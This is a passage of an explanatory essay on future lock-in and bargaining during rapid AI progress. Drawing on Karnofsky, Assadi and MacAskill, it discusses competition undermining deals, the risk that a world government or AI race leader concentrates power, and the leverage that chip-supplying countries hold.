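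This requires developers to give an AI complicated goals and confirm that it has them, which they can't yet do reliably. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be humanity's most important century, but he names lock-in as a weak point of that argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that the blog Overcoming Bias had criticised it.

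Competition could also undermine a deal before anyone built such an enforcer. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the spread of farming as a precedent. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory, even though hardly anyone would have chosen the result. Similarly, a group that uses its galaxies for art could lose territory to one that puts everything into expansion.

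Assadi identifies three conditions that might prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or defences good enough for groups to ignore their rivals. If the future can't be chosen without at least one of these, the risk is at least the probability that all three are missing. For example, if each has a 60 percent chance of arising when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is at least 0.4³, or about 6 percent. Assadi suggests that technology might help with coordination, since cryptography could let states reveal only the facts that matter for a bargain, and reliable lie detectors could help leaders prove their intentions.

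A world government that could enforce a bargain could also ignore it. MacAskill warns that leaders who secure power for 10 years might use that time to secure it for another 20, and then for 40. An enforcer meant to be temporary could become permanent this way, so the parties would need separate control over its AI systems from the start.

Concentrated power also removes the reason to bargain. MacAskill argues that a country leading the AI race should prefer a guaranteed 80 percent of a very large pool of resources to an 80 percent chance of getting all of it. This is persuasive for leaders who mainly want security and prosperity for their people, since even a small share would provide both. But a leader who values resources in proportion to their quantity is indifferent, because both options have the same expected value. A leader who has already won gets everything without a deal, and the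 losers may have nothing left to offer.

Sharmake hopes that such a ruler would soon run out of selfish uses for money. Forethought's calculations partly support this. With diminishing returns to private spending, one ruler can give more to the shared good than many people who fail to coordinate, because one person's private wants cost less to satisfy than everyone's. In some of these cases, many people who do coordinate give even more. But the ruler would decide alone what counts as a shared good, and MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become dictators are more prone than average to sadism and narcissism.

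Groups therefore have more bargaining power while others still depend on them. MacAskill points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control important parts of the advanced chip supply, which would give them considerable influence early in a period of rapid AI progress. They could ask for a share of the benefits and of control in return for continued supply. If they wait until the leading country can make its own chips, they will have much less to trade.
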